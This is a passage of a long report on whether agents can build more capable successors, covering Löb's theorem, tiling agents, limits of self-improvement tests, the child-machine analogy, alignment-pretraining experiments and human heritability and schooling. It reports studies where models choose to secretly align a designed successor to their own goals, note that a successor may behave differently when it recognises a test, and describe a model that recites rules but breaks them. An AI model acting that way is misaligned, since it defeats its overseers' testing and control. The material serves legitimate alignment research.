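Alexander defends rank as a measure of intelligence by arguing that naming higher and higher ordinals takes creativity and a talent for finding patterns. He adds that no agent can reach the top of this scale, whereas for any given IQ test somebody can write an otherwise unintelligent program that scores brilliantly. But he admits that an agent could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what rank measures. That name is fair, since a successor of lower level could still solve a wider range of problems than its maker, and this report's question is about that broader ability.

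This objection doesn't affect the result about lines of makers, because that result can be stated without the measure. The result is that there is no endless line of such agents in which each knows the next one's code and knows that the next one is truthful.

A program can easily print a copy of itself, and the copy has the same level as the original. Alexander argues that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the original cannot know that its copy is truthful. If it did, it would know both its own code and its own truthfulness, and the logician W. N. Reinhardt had shown that no agent of this kind can know both. Von Neumann's machine avoids the problem because it copies its description without having to approve the result.

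A perfect reasoner that insisted on certainty could not vouch for an equal, such as its own copy, or even for itself, so its problem does not come from the successor's greater intelligence.

### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) met the same difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which studies AI systems that rewrite themselves. They considered agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

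Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules that can do arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. People who trust T believe that if T proves a statement S, then S is true. One might expect T to be able to prove this too. Löb showed that T can prove it only for statements that T can already prove. In symbols, with □S for "T proves S",

if T proves (□S → S), then T proves S.

The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then S". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in the language of arithmetic. Now suppose T can prove that if T proves S, then S is true. T can reason like this:

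1. Suppose that T proves L. T can check that proof, so T also proves that T proves L.
2. L means that if T proves L, then S. Since T proves L and proves that it proves L, it proves S.
3. By assumption, if T proves S, then S is true. So if T proves L, then S is true.
4. But that is exactly what L means, so T has now proved L.
5. T can check this proof as well, so it knows that T proves L. By step 3, S is true.

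T has now proved S, and the argument didn't depend on what S was. So if T could prove that its own proofs of every statement are correct, it could also prove that 1 = 2.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Imagine an agent that runs a factory and takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It would like to build a successor that also uses T and follows the same rule. It seems that an agent should be happy to hand over to another agent with exactly its own standards, but it gets stuck:

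1. It cannot go through all the successor's future actions one at a time, so it needs a general proof that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
3. To complete the argument, it has to prove that if T proves an action is safe, then the action is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. To prove it for every action, it would have to be able to prove that every action is safe, including flooding the factory.

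The agent therefore never approves the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the same problem for a machine that can rewrite its own code. Before doing so, the machine must establish that it will reason correctly afterwards, but it cannot even establish that it reasons correctly now.

The agent can approve a weaker successor. T₀ is the original system, and T₁ is T₀ with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, where the sequence ends.

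Starting with a system that includes all the numbered ones would not help much, because the first successor would have to use a particular one, such as T₁₀₀₀, and at most a thousand generations could follow it. Trust runs out in the same way as the levels in Alexander's theorem. A successor that could prove more than its maker would be even harder to approve, because the maker would have to trust additional proofs as well as all its own.

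### Changing the rules of proof

A maker could avoid the obstacle by checking each of the successor's proofs before letting it act. Since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, the maker could supervise a far better mathematician this way. But the maker would have to keep up with the successor forever, and would only ever approve individual actions.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found ways to avoid the decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* reports that they gave two constructions of an endless line of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a level of deductive power that the designer sets at the start. Alexander mentions similar endless chains of mathematical theories, but says they work only in languages weaker than the ones his agents understand.

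*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Philosophers and computer scientists commonly assume that an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, knows that it knows them, and knows whatever its logic can prove. With self-referential sentences, these assumptions are enough to derive Löb's theorem. If the logic also includes the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, it can prove every statement and is therefore inconsistent. The paper shows that several standard logics are inconsistent in this way and proposes two that are not. Any logic that avoids the problem has to give up or restrict one of the usual assumptions about a perfect reasoner, which may matter little because no known reasoner is perfect.

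### Trust without certainty

Another response is to stop asking for proof. The researcher Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent might be highly confident in its successor's conclusions without being certain of them.

Ordinary probability theory is awkward here because it requires a reasoner to give every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a less demanding standard called *logical induction*. A reasoner of this kind treats the probability of a statement as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and it revises its prices as it computes. It meets the standard if no betting strategy a computer can carry out reasonably quickly can win unlimited money from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

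For example, the reasoner may not have had time to calculate whether a certain very distant digit of pi is a 7. If it kept charging 50 cents for tickets on such statements, someone with a simple strategy could make a fortune by betting against them, because only about one digit in ten is a 7. The reasoner therefore has to learn to charge about 10 cents until it can work out the answer.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its own later judgment. Roughly, if all it knows is that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more. Löb's theorem rules out this sort of trust for an agent that needs proofs. However, the guarantee holds only in the long run. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because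 it has not yet had time to think.

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. They sketch a proof that, under certain assumptions, an agent will trust its own later decisions without knowing what they will be. At each point, the agent takes the action with the best expected results, judged by the beliefs it started with. It would gain nothing by rewriting itself now to force a particular decision later, because the forced decision can be no better than the best one available at that time, and the agent knows that its later self will look for the best one.

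The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. One of them excludes problems where the agent has to coordinate its own decisions. For example, an agent might have to choose between a red and a green button twice, losing its memory in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that it will probably press red the other time, it will press red this time too. It would do better to rewrite itself to always press green.

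The agent also has to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they consider it a weakness of the proof. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to replace this assumption with an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns, but the claim still needs independent checking.

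Even with weaker assumptions, the result would apply only to an agent and its later self, which follows the same rule from the same starting beliefs. A more intelligent successor might use a different rule, and that might be why it is more intelligent.

### Relying on tests

Real makers mostly rely on tests rather than proofs. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on formal proofs, but studied them because they seemed to be the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a proof about the outside world has to start from assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is a good objection to a proof that a successor will run a hospital well, but it matters less for a proof that the successor's chess endgame table is correct, because that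 is a question of pure mathematics.

Tests can provide good evidence. If a successor passes every one of 3,000 tests chosen at random from the situations it will later face, its maker can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand times. But it could still fail hundreds of times in a million decisions. The calculation also holds only if the future resembles the tests and the successor behaves the same way in both, which it might not do if it can recognise a test.

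*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on testing when no human is involved. No automatic test can always finish and, for every program, accept proposed new versions that are better and reject those that are not.

Suppose somebody claims to have a test that can always tell whether a new program is better than the current one. The current program prints 0, and a better program would print 1. A programmer submits a new version that contains a copy of the test and runs it on the new version's own code. If the test accepts the new version, the new version prints 0 and is no better. If the test rejects it, the new version prints 1 and is an improvement. The test is wrong either way. Moser and colleagues show that even a test that makes random choices cannot be right at least two-thirds of the time on every program. Keeping the test secret makes a program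 that defeats it harder to write, but such a program still exists.

A test that accepts a new version only with a proof that it is better will never accept a bad change, but it will miss infinitely many real improvements. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving program that uses this kind of test and called it a Gödel machine. The theorem does not apply to a test that consults a human, but the human could still judge wrongly.

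In practice, makers set a time limit and try a limited number of candidates. The mischievous program then fails, because it cannot finish running the whole test inside itself before its own time is up. A maker can reliably find any candidate that scores better within the limit, but a better score does not guarantee a better program. Moser and colleagues give a series of programs that shows why. With ten tasks, it runs as follows:

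| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved too late | Never solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 4 updates | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the program quick at one more task and useless at another. The test score rises every time, so the maker accepts every update, and by the end, without anyone trying to cheat, the program can solve only half of what it could at the start. Moser and colleagues recommend testing again from time to time with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss in this example. But whatever limit the maker chooses, some failures will take longer to appear.

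## The case that making a successor is like raising a child

Parents start with a baby that can do almost nothing, teach it what they know, and send it to people who know more. They cannot prove that the child will turn out well, and they do not test a hundred children and keep the best one. Still, some children end up more able than their parents. People who hold the fifth position think a maker could produce a more intelligent successor in much the same way.

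### Turing's child machine

Turing came to the idea partly because he wanted a faster method than writing the whole program by hand. He guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a human in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

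Turing observed that an adult mind depends on its state at birth, its education and its other experiences. A programmer could write a much simpler program that imitates a child, called a *child machine*, and then educate it, instead of trying to imitate the adult mind directly. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that something like it would be easy to program. He assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

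Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right the first time. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to correct it. The experimenter therefore deliberately selects the learner's structure as well as teaching it, whereas human parents provide only the upbringing.

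Turing thought the machine would need unusual schooling. Without legs, it could not fetch coal when asked, and he feared that the other children at school would make "excessive fun of it". But Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind as a small child, received an education, so he concluded that teaching is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other by some means.

### Why rewards are not enough

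Turing's simplest child machines learned from punishments and rewards. Muehlenbein's *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks* describes a version that Turing worked out on paper. The machine starts with a mostly blank table of instructions. When it reaches a blank, it chooses one of two alternatives at random and records the choice provisionally. A "pleasure" signal makes these entries permanent, and a "pain" signal erases them. In 1950 Turing reported that he had taught one child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success.

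Turing saw that a pupil who receives only rewards and punishments cannot learn more from the teacher than those signals carry. His example was "Casabianca", a poem that British children used to learn by heart. Its first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 33 characters, including spaces. A child who had to discover each character through yes-or-no questions would need nearly five questions per character, or about 160 altogether. If every "no" came with a blow, the child would receive about 80 blows before starting the second line. Turing therefore also wanted an "unemotional" channel, such as a language in which the teacher could state facts and give orders. Developers now train language models in a similar way, first on text and then with rewards.

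According to Muehlenbein, Turing also thought that an infant's mind needs both discipline, meaning obedience to the teacher, and initiative to become intelligent. Turing defined initiative only as whatever else intelligence requires. A maker who wants a more intelligent successor needs it to have initiative, which a pupil cannot get by obeying. Turing expected the teacher to understand the pupil least in the later stages of its education, but thought the teacher might still predict its behaviour to some extent.

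Muehlenbein contrasts Turing with von Neumann, who he thinks doubted that teaching could produce artificial intelligence. Von Neumann considered how someone might explain what makes two shapes look alike. Triangles with straight sides are easy to describe, but there are also triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in them, and so on without any clear end. He suspected that the shortest complete description might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain. This is a serious problem for a teacher who has to put everything into words, but less so for one who can point at a thousand triangles and let the pupil work out what they have in common.

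### Later versions of the idea

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec described future robots as the offspring of human minds. He expected them to work for us at first and then, like other children, to go their own way while we, their elderly parents, faded away. He regarded this succession as natural and did not try to prevent it.

In *Raising AI* (2025), De Kai, a pioneer of online translation, argues that people should think of AI as something they are raising, not an enemy to defend against. He considers the public its parents because AI copies people as children copy their parents. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a critical review, accepts the comparison but objects that children also copy classmates and neighbours, who are not their parents. A parent takes responsibility for a child and controls its early surroundings, and the users of an AI system do neither. The review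 instead compares research scientists to evolution, the engineers who train a model to its early parents, and the public to the community the child moves through. This seems right, because users do not become a model's makers just by writing things that may reach it as outside information.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes building values into a model's training text from the first token. Developers usually give a model most of its abilities first and try to correct its values afterwards, which the paper compares to putting lipstick on a pig. The new text would read as the experiences of a single "I", who picks up *Moby-Dick*, talks to a kind grandfather and reflects on what it has learned. Simple lessons would come before difficult ones, so a definition of honesty might appear early and a dilemma in medical ethics much later.

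That would be too much text for people to rewrite, so an existing AI model would do it. People can easily talk current models out of their good behaviour, but Aydin and colleagues think such a model could still be a safe teacher if nobody tried to corrupt it. Its pupil could then hold the same values more firmly than the teacher does. Aydin and colleagues offer this as a vision, without evidence that it works.

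In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compared AI to a mother and its human makers to her baby. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would look after people even after it had surpassed them.

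### Ability and values are separate

These proposals contain two different claims, that rearing can produce ability beyond the parent's and that it can pass on the parent's values. Turing was mainly interested in the first, and Aydin and colleagues in the second.

A devout couple might raise a daughter who becomes a much better scholar than either of them and uses her learning to reject their religion. Her upbringing succeeded in developing her abilities but failed to pass on her parents' beliefs. The first aim can even work against the second, because a child who reasons better than her parents is more likely to find the flaws in what they taught her.

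To create a more intelligent successor on purpose, a maker needs only the first claim to be true. Few people deny it for human children, who learn from books, other adults and their own experience as well as from their parents. The claim less obviously applies to machines, because a child also starts with a brain that can learn from these sources.

### The detached lever

Yudkowsky attacked the comparison in 2008, in *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The name comes from a science-fiction plot he heard about at a convention. Aliens have a ship that can pass through asteroids. The heroes capture it, pull off the lever that controls this power, and take the lever back to their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook the machinery because it is hidden and always there, whereas the lever is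 visible and moves.

He argues that kind parents are a lever of this sort. His main example is an animal's fur. An animal that always grows thick fur needs genes for the fur. An animal that grows it only in cold weather needs those genes, plus a way to sense the cold and a connection between the two. The second animal therefore needs more built-in machinery, but it seems to need less, because anyone can put it in a cold place, watch the fur grow, and conclude that the cold alone caused it.

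Yudkowsky thinks that children who respond to a good upbringing are like the second animal. Natural selection shaped humans over millions of years of living in groups, and they tend to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred. Parents rely on this *innate structure*, which a learner has before it learns anything and which determines how it responds to experience. Innate structure also limits what parents can do. Yudkowsky claims that Soviet propaganda could not produce selfless workers because no human childhood produces selfless adults. Nor could anyone raise a fish as a Mormon or educate a lizard by sending it to college.

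An AI would have none of these responses unless its makers put them there. Yudkowsky imagines a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and says that being raised by loving parents would not change that goal. Makers who knew how to build a machine that becomes kind when people treat it kindly could more easily build one that is kind however people treat it.

The economist Robin Hanson agreed that treating an AI like a human child would not be enough, but asked whether the grown AI would still depend on the environment that raised it. Yudkowsky answered that it would, in whatever way its makers had programmed the young AI to. That answer is fair, and it applies to ability as much as to kindness. Even the best schooling would teach a child machine nothing unless its makers had given it a way to learn.

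A way of learning can still be simpler than what it learns, because the fur-coat rule only compares a response with the same response plus a sensor. When what has to be learned is very complicated, relying on the environment can make the learner much simpler. A program that copies any text it receives needs only a few lines, but a program that prints an encyclopedia without any input has to contain the encyclopedia in some form. Building in unconditional kindness is easier only if somebody can specify kindness, which nobody has managed to do.

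### Learning human responses from human writing

Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were really going to write the code that would make an AI resent its low status and plot rebellion as a human might. Nobody wrote that code, but language models can produce convincing resentment. They learned to predict text written by people who were resentful, grateful, jealous or kind, and they could not do this well without picking up how people tend to respond to insults and favours. Natural selection shaped the genes behind these responses, and training can recover at least some of the patterns from text.

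This weakens Yudkowsky's objection considerably, but a model that can imitate a grateful child is not necessarily grateful, since it can also imitate a swindler. A human child has more or less one character for its parents to shape, whereas Aydin and colleagues describe an ordinary model as a mixture of all the people who wrote its training text. The right prompt can bring out any of them.

Turing's notebook comparison also looks half right. A language model starts with more or less random weights, and its training procedure is simple compared with what it learns. But it needs far more training than he expected. A child who heard 20,000 words a day for twenty years would hear about 146 million. Even small research models now train on around 500 billion tokens, thousands of times as much. Human children probably manage with so little because they start with a lot of useful structure.

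### Experiments with a model's upbringing

Researchers can train several models that differ only in the text they learn from, an experiment nobody could ethically run on children. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary text, and another from the same text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving well in difficult situations for one model and badly for the other.

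The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations with two possible actions each. In one, an AI has to design its own successor, and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. The researchers counted the second choice as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers want. They had written documents about some of the situations but not others, to see whether the lessons would carry over. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

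| What the model read | Situations the invented documents covered | Situations they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and a larger effect than removing the subject altogether. All four models then went through the same further training as assistants. When the researchers also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after this training, which is not what we would expect if training a model were like raising a child.

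*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the proposal to raise models. Three of the people who had made that proposal were on the team. The researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, and inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of the documents. In each reflection, an imagined assistant commented on what it had just read in light of a written set of values. One model was trained with the reflections throughout, another with them only near the end, and a third without them.

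The test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers that somebody faked the trial results for a life-saving drug, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug. The model trained on the reflections from the start favoured the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them only later, and 18 points less often than the model never trained on them. In smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, these differences were only about four and two points.

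The two experiments gave different results on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of the basic training, whereas late reflections didn't help with the dilemmas in the other experiment. They did help models resist people who tried to trick them into harmful answers, so the best time to teach something may depend on what it is. Both teams also relied on a choice between two written options, which is more like asking a child what he would do than watching him do it.

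Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few later lessons could undo a large number of earlier ones. They invented a task in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by obeying a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest ship. They trained one model first on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who obey the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 examples instead showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

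In conversation, the second version still knew the charter and supported it about as much as the first. Aydin and colleagues had hoped for models that behave well without reciting rules, as many decent people do, but this one recited the rules and broke them. They could reply that it learned the charter too late, after its basic training. In the other experiment, the early reflections did affect values for longer, keeping some of their advantage after further training in chemistry. But Minder and colleagues did not test whether that advantage would survive reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

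Even unrelated training can weaken the values a model was taught earlier. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught a model compassion for animals with about 3,000 documents. It scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model that learned from questions and answers, though the first model had also read about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

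### How machines differ from children

AI developers choose a model's structure and how it learns, whereas parents do not design their child's brain, so developers are responsible for much that parents can leave to nature. A defender can answer that Turing included this design work in his proposal, and that it gives the makers an advantage because they can change a child machine that learns badly, or save a copy and try a different education. Parents cannot repeat a childhood. De Kai himself compares designing new learning programs to inventing "more advanced species of newborns". This is a good answer about what the makers are able to do, but a defender who gives it concedes that they do something very different from what parents do.

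Children also share their parents' nature. A father can guess what will frighten or comfort his son because similar things once frightened or comforted him, but he can't use his own experience to guess how a machine will react. Aydin and colleagues answer that humans are the only example anyone has of a general intelligence acquiring human values, so it makes sense to learn from how they do it. Training on human writing also gives a model something in common with us. But the model learned human responses because they help to predict text, and nobody knows whether those responses would still guide it if it were much more intelligent than the people who wrote the text.

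Finally, children grow up among adults of roughly their own eventual ability, so even a brilliant child meets teachers, rivals and police officers who can stop him if he behaves badly. A successor far more able than its makers might meet nobody who could stop it. Defenders of the analogy can reply that even such a machine starts out less able than its makers, so they could teach it good values before it overtakes them. But those values would have to last through everything it learns afterwards, and the experiments with ships and animals give reason to doubt that they would.

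Hinton answers that nobody needs to control a more intelligent being if it cares enough about those who depend on it. Mothers show that such care is possible. But a baby's cry only triggers its mother's care, which also depends on hormones and brain circuits that natural selection built and that nobody knows how to reproduce in a machine.

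## How far children surpass their parents and teachers

Raising a child is a useful model for making a successor only if upbringing affects how far children surpass the people who raise them. Many children surpass their parents, but some would have done so whoever raised them.

Most of the research measures ability by IQ. Test-makers set the average score for each age group at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. IQ tests leave out a good deal, but they suit this question better than a chess rating because they cover several kinds of reasoning.

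### Regression to the mean

Very tall parents tend to have children who are taller than average but shorter than they are. This is *regression to the mean*, and it happens with IQ as well. Animal breeders predict its size with the *breeder's equation*, which *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* gives as

response = heritability × selection differential.

The *selection differential* is how far the chosen parents' average lies from their population's average. The *response* is how far their children's average lies from that same population average. *Heritability*, written h², is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences of the kind parents pass on.

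If the heritability of IQ is 0.5 and two parents average 130, they are 30 points above the population mean of 100. The children of such couples will average 0.5 × 30, or 15, points above the mean, which is an IQ of 115.

The other 15 points disappear because people who score 130 have usually been fortunate twice. They have better genes than average for the test, and they have also had better luck, such as a healthy childhood, a good school or a good night's sleep before the test. They pass on the genes but not the luck. (In real families they may pass on some of the luck too, by sending their children to the same good school. The equation ignores this.)

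The children of these couples vary around an average of 115, because each parent passes on a random half of his or her genes and each child has its own luck. If people choose partners without regard to IQ, the parents' average accounts for h⁴/2 of the variation among children, which is 12.5% here. The remaining 87.5% gives the children of these couples a standard deviation of 15 × √0.875, or about 14. A score of 130 is 1.07 standard deviations above their average, so about 14% of them will exceed it.

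The same calculation for other couples gives these results:

| Parents' average IQ | Children's average IQ | Children who exceed their parents' average |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 92.5 | 70% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 115 | 107.5 | 30% |
| 130 | 115 | 14% |
| 145 | 122.5 | 5% |

Surpassing one's parents is therefore common, especially for people whose parents are below average. Most children of very able parents fall short of them. But on the same assumptions, people who score 130 have parents who average only 107.5, because far more couples are near the average than at 130, so most very able people have surpassed their parents.

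The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, and researchers disagree about the real one. Twin studies estimate heritability by comparing how alike identical and fraternal twins are. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* cites twin estimates of 41% at age nine and 66% at seventeen, which would put our couple's average child at about 112 or 120. But the best DNA-based score in the same paper predicts only 12% of the variation in general ability at 25. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post on the geneticist's blog The Infinitesimal, gives a heritability estimate of 14%, based on sibling DNA comparisons and counting only common genetic variants. Rare variants may account for some of the gap, or twin studies may overestimate heritability.

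Whatever the right number is, very little of the gain is the parents' doing. They may choose each other partly for intelligence, but they don't choose which half of their genes each child gets. A child who surpasses them because of a lucky combination of genes is a product of blind variation, like von Neumann's machine with the extra switches.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can now come closer to directed selection. One cycle typically yields about five viable embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. The parents then have the clinic implant the embryo with the highest score.

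In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated how much embryo selection would raise a child's IQ. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests, then simulated the DNA of ten or fifty offspring for each pair. The parents were all men, but this doesn't affect the calculation. The embryo with the highest score would be expected to have an IQ about 2.5 points above the average of its siblings when chosen from five embryos, and about 3 points above when chosen from ten.

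The gain is small because the score explained only 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Karavani and colleagues showed that the average gain is roughly proportional to

σ × r × √(log n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the trait, r is the correlation between score and trait, and n is the number of embryos. The logarithm and the square root make extra embryos almost worthless after the first few. Choosing from a thousand would bring only about 1.7 times the gain of choosing from ten. A better score helps more, and one that explained four times as much of the variation would double the gain.

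For a couple who average 130, a gain of 2.5 points would raise the expected IQ of their child from 115 to 117.5, and the chance that the child exceeds 130 from about 14% to about 19%. Any particular couple could easily be disappointed. Karavani and colleagues worked out a favourable case in which the score explains 15% of the variation and average parents choose from ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the chance that it will be below 100 is still about one in four. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports the same team's check on real families with about ten adult children each. The child with the best score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families.

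Recent estimates from people who do not sell these tests are still modest. Polyakov (2026), in *Want a tall, smart child?*, reports that modelling shows a benefit of "perhaps a few IQ points", and that even this is extremely uncertain. The Infinitesimal calculated earlier that using a perfect score based on common variants to select among ten embryos would gain about six points.

Companies that sell embryo selection claim larger gains. Herasight estimated a gain of six IQ points from choosing among five embryos, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Its competitor Nucleus Genomics advertised 14 points in September 2026, but MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) explains that this is the predicted gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. That overstates the benefit, because few parents would have picked the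 worst embryo without the test. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus's technical paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about seven points from ten embryos and five points from five.

These smaller figures are possible. Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variation in ability between siblings. If so, the formula of Karavani and colleagues gives a gain of about five points from five embryos and six from ten. The argument is therefore mostly about the 19%. The Infinitesimal treats 14% as the most a score of this kind could explain. Nucleus adjusted its figure for the unreliability of the test, which may account for some of the difference. An American advertising watchdog recommended that the company stop implying that it can tell which embryo will be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

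Other critics doubt that the scores will work as well on embryos as on the adults who supplied the data. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, points out that most of those adults had European ancestors, and that a variant's effect can change from one generation to another. Many of the adults are now in their fifties and sixties, and Polyakov notes that they grew up in a very different environment. Selecting for one trait can also select for others, and Carmi Lab mentions higher risks of autism and anorexia. *PEStimate*, a model of disease risk, points out that parents gain nothing from choosing an embryo that never becomes a baby, so the benefit depends on the number of possible births rather than the number of embryos. The same applies to IQ. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not use the technique at present.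 Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, suggests that governments consider prohibiting it, partly because parents may come to treat children as products that failed to meet expectations.

Nobody has measured the adult IQ of a child selected in this way. Even if the sellers are right, a gain of five or six points would offset less than half of the drop that regression to the mean predicts between the couple at 130 and their child.

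### What a year of school adds

Schooling is a more familiar way of trying to make children more able, and the evidence for it is better. Simply comparing people who stayed at school with people who left earlier can mislead, because clever children tend to stay longer. Researchers therefore look for cases where something other than ability decided how much schooling a child got.

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but districts made the change at different times, more or less at random. Every young man took an intelligence test at about 19, when he entered military service. Economists compared more than 100,000 of these men and estimated that each extra year of school had added 3.7 IQ points, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*.

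In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined results like this one in a meta-analysis. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* gives its size as 142 estimates from 42 sets of data, covering over 600,000 people. The gain from a year of education was between about one and five points, depending on the method:

| Comparison | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Children of almost the same age, born just before or just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 points |
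| People whose government made them stay at school longer, and people who could leave | 2.06 points |
| People with the same earlier test score but different amounts of later education | 1.20 points |

The lowest estimate is also the least secure. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that it may partly reflect errors in the earlier test. Imagine two boys who both score 110 at school, but one has a cold that day and would normally have scored 116. The boy with the cold is more likely to go to university, and he will probably do better than the other boy on a test years later. It will look as if university raised his intelligence, even though he was more able all along.

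The largest estimate, five points per year of school, comes from young children, and an early advantage may shrink once other children have had the same lessons. Multiplying it by twelve years therefore doesn't show that education adds 60 points.

Researchers also dispute what these points measure. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the general ability that seems to lie behind this *g*. If schooling raised *g*, it should improve performance on all the tests that depend on it. Ritchie had earlier examined this with Timothy Bates and Ian Deary, using data from about 1,100 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten further tests at around 70. Those with more education had improved more, but separate gains in particular skills fitted the results better than a rise in *g*.

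The meta-analysis found gains in every broad category of ability it covered. This seems to support the view that schooling raises general ability, but teaching many separate skills would also improve scores on many kinds of test. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes how lessons could affect reasoning as well as knowledge, for example by making constant demands on memory or by teaching general strategies, though some of those strategies may only help with taking tests.

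The dispute matters less here than it does to psychologists, because someone who has become better at many separate skills can solve a wider range of problems whether or not *g* has changed. The more serious limitation is that these studies compare pupils with other pupils, not with their teachers. They show that people can deliberately raise ability as tests measure it, but not how far pupils can surpass their teachers.

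### Rising and falling scores

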